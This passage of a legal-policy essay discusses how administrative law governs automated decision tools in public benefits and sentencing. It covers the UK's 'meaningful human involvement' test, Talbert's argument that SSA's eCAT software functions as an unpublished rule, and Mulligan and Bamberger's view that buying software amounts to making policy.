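Once the duties apply, the benefits official's 98% does not by itself breach them, because the Act sets no minimum override rate. The two minutes spent on each case could cause more trouble for the employer. If the office sets a target of 30 cases an hour and each file takes ten minutes to read, the official has the authority to override the score but no real opportunity to find out when to do so. This is close to Green's objection that laws require oversight without creating the conditions for it. The Act at least names some of those conditions, though a regulator would have to check workloads as well as training certificates.

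The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also replaced the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission, provided the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, and so would cover many decisions about disability benefits.

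The UK test starts from what the person contributes, whereas SCHUFA starts from the weight of the score. Suppose a second official spends half an hour on each file, interviews claimants, and also approves 98% of recommendations. That official's involvement looks meaningful under the UK wording. In the EU, a claimant could still argue that the score played the determining role, although the official's careful work would be good evidence against that. The two tests are more likely to give the same answer for the official who takes two minutes.

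### When software works as a rule

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. This requirement does not apply to general statements of policy or to rules about the agency's own organisation and procedure. An agency can therefore save time by calling a document guidance, but courts look at how the document works. In *General Electric v. EPA* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington treated a document as binding in practice if its wording appears binding or the agency applies it as binding.

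In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) applies this idea of binding practical effect to software, arguing that a program can restrict officials across thousands of cases just as a written rule does, even if no one has published it for comment. The main example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the Social Security Administration (SSA) requires examiners to use when they first decide disability claims.

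eCAT is rule-based and does not score or predict anything. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe it as an electronic questionnaire that leads examiners along a path that complies with agency policy. The path follows a five-step test:

1. Is the person already doing substantial paid work?
2. Is there a severe impairment that will last long enough?
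3. Is it as serious as one of roughly 200 listed conditions?
4. Could the person still do a previous job?
5. Could the person do other work that exists in significant numbers, given their age, education and experience?

The stakes are high, since a successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 in benefits over a lifetime, as well as health insurance.

Published regulations set out the five steps, and eCAT does not change them. According to Talbert, however, it determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and how they explain their reasoning. eCAT then produces the agency's official explanation of the decision, which becomes part of the file that judges later read. If eCAT leaves out a lawful line of reasoning, it will also be missing from the file, and the judge has no reason to ask whether the examiner rejected that reasoning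 or never had the chance to use it.

As evidence that such choices affect outcomes, Talbert cites an SSA notice, Administrative Message 14056. It accompanied a new version of eCAT that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using one of the agency's medical-vocational rules to decide a claim. These rules direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on facts such as age, education and remaining capacity for work. SSA made the change in the software without amending the regulation.

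This example may prove less than Talbert wants. The word "inadvertently" suggests that SSA already regarded this use of the rule as a mistake. If so, the new version stopped examiners from misapplying the law without taking away any lawful option. Talbert also gives no figures for how many claims came out differently. As Talbert acknowledges, ICE is a stronger case because it removed "release" from the recommendations its software could make.

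To keep the argument within bounds, Talbert would apply it only to systems that meet three conditions:

- Officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits legally permissible lines of reasoning across cases.
- Its output forms part of the official record that courts review.

Agencies would have to disclose the main design features of these systems, but not the source code, and consider whether major changes need public comment. Minor changes to screens or cut-offs would not count as major unless they altered the available reasoning or materially affected outcomes.

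### The reply that internal tools are procedural

An agency can answer that eCAT organises work and does not change the law. Examiners have always filled in forms, and a form has to put its questions in some order. If SSA had to invite comments on each new version, it might leave known faults in place for months. Structured tools also address inconsistency and error. Glaze and colleagues describe wide differences between disability judges, which seem to come from subjective factors, and shortcuts that sometimes led staff to the wrong result. When SSA's appeals office examined errors, it found that nearly all were inadvertent.

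Claimants can also ask for reconsideration of the first examiner's decision and then for a hearing, where an administrative law judge considers the case afresh and accepts new evidence. The judge is not limited to the options in eCAT. This makes Talbert's claim about the record weaker for people who reach a hearing, but others give up before then. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants waited more than a year for an appeal, and nearly 110,000 people died before they received a final decision.

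When an agency calls a change procedural, courts still examine its effects on the public. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Transportation Security Administration should have invited comments before making body scanners a primary method of screening at airports, although the agency had called the change procedural. The court let the agency keep using the scanners while it consulted the public. A similar order could address the worry about delay by letting a benefits agency keep its software running while it took comments on a disputed feature.

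Talbert accepts that organising a workflow is procedural unless the design builds in a judgment about substance. By that standard, the order of eCAT's screens would usually not require public comment, but a screen that prevented examiners from giving a lawful reason for paying a claim might. Cases between these are harder, such as a default that examiners can change only by writing a long justification.

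The invented official follows 98% of recommendations, but this is weak evidence of a rule because one person's habit is not agency policy. The evidence would be stronger if the whole office followed 98% of recommendations and managers questioned every override. It would be stronger still if headquarters had set the two minutes as a target, because the agency would then have made independent judgment impractical. The system might still fail Talbert's second condition. If the official can pay any claim and type any lawful reason into the file, the software has not blocked any line of reasoning, even if the official rarely uses that freedom.

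The reverse can happen with eCAT. An examiner might spend two hours on a claim and follow no recommendation, so nobody would call the decision automated, yet the program could still have excluded the same lawful argument from every file. A law that covers only rubber-stamping would not apply here.

### Policy made by buying software

Both approaches mostly examine a tool that is already in use. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that agencies often give away policy choices earlier, when they buy the system. It focuses on machine learning and identifies five design choices that set policy: what the system optimises, which outcome it predicts, the type of model, the training data, and the way people interact with the result. Governments usually buy these systems as they buy other supplies. Procurement law protects fair bidding and good prices. Only a losing bidder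 can generally challenge the choice, and the people the system will score have no part in it.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. The state's courts may not use gender as a factor in sentencing, yet nobody in the litigation could establish exactly how COMPAS used it. The state said that the tool compared each offender with a group of the same gender. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government argued against hearing it, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about the question, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor.

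Other agencies seem to have been no better informed. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the developers had built it. The documents that agencies released showed that in most instances they had no access to the algorithm or the model's design, although secrecy could explain some of the missing information. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

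Mulligan and Bamberger propose relying on a different part of administrative law, the ban on "arbitrary and capricious" action, which requires an agency to give reasons for its choices. An agency would have to bring in technical experts, deliberate about the choices that limit later discretion, and make the political choices visible, for example by publishing impact assessments. They also favour "contestable design", meaning software that exposes its built-in values and prompts users to question them. States and counties run many of the tools in this field, but the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not bind them, so their duty would have to come from state law or the purchasing contract.

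This approach would also catch some failures that can't be detected from how an official handles cases. Suppose the benefits agency bought its program from a company that chose the cut-off for refusing claims, and nobody at the agency asked why. Even if the official slowed down to twenty minutes a case and overrode half the recommendations, the agency would still have no reasons of its own for the cut-off. If the agency had instead chosen the cut-off after studying past claims and hearing from claimants, it would have met Mulligan and Bamberger's main demand. They would still count the two-minute target as a policy choice that needs a justification, because it determines how the official works with the score.
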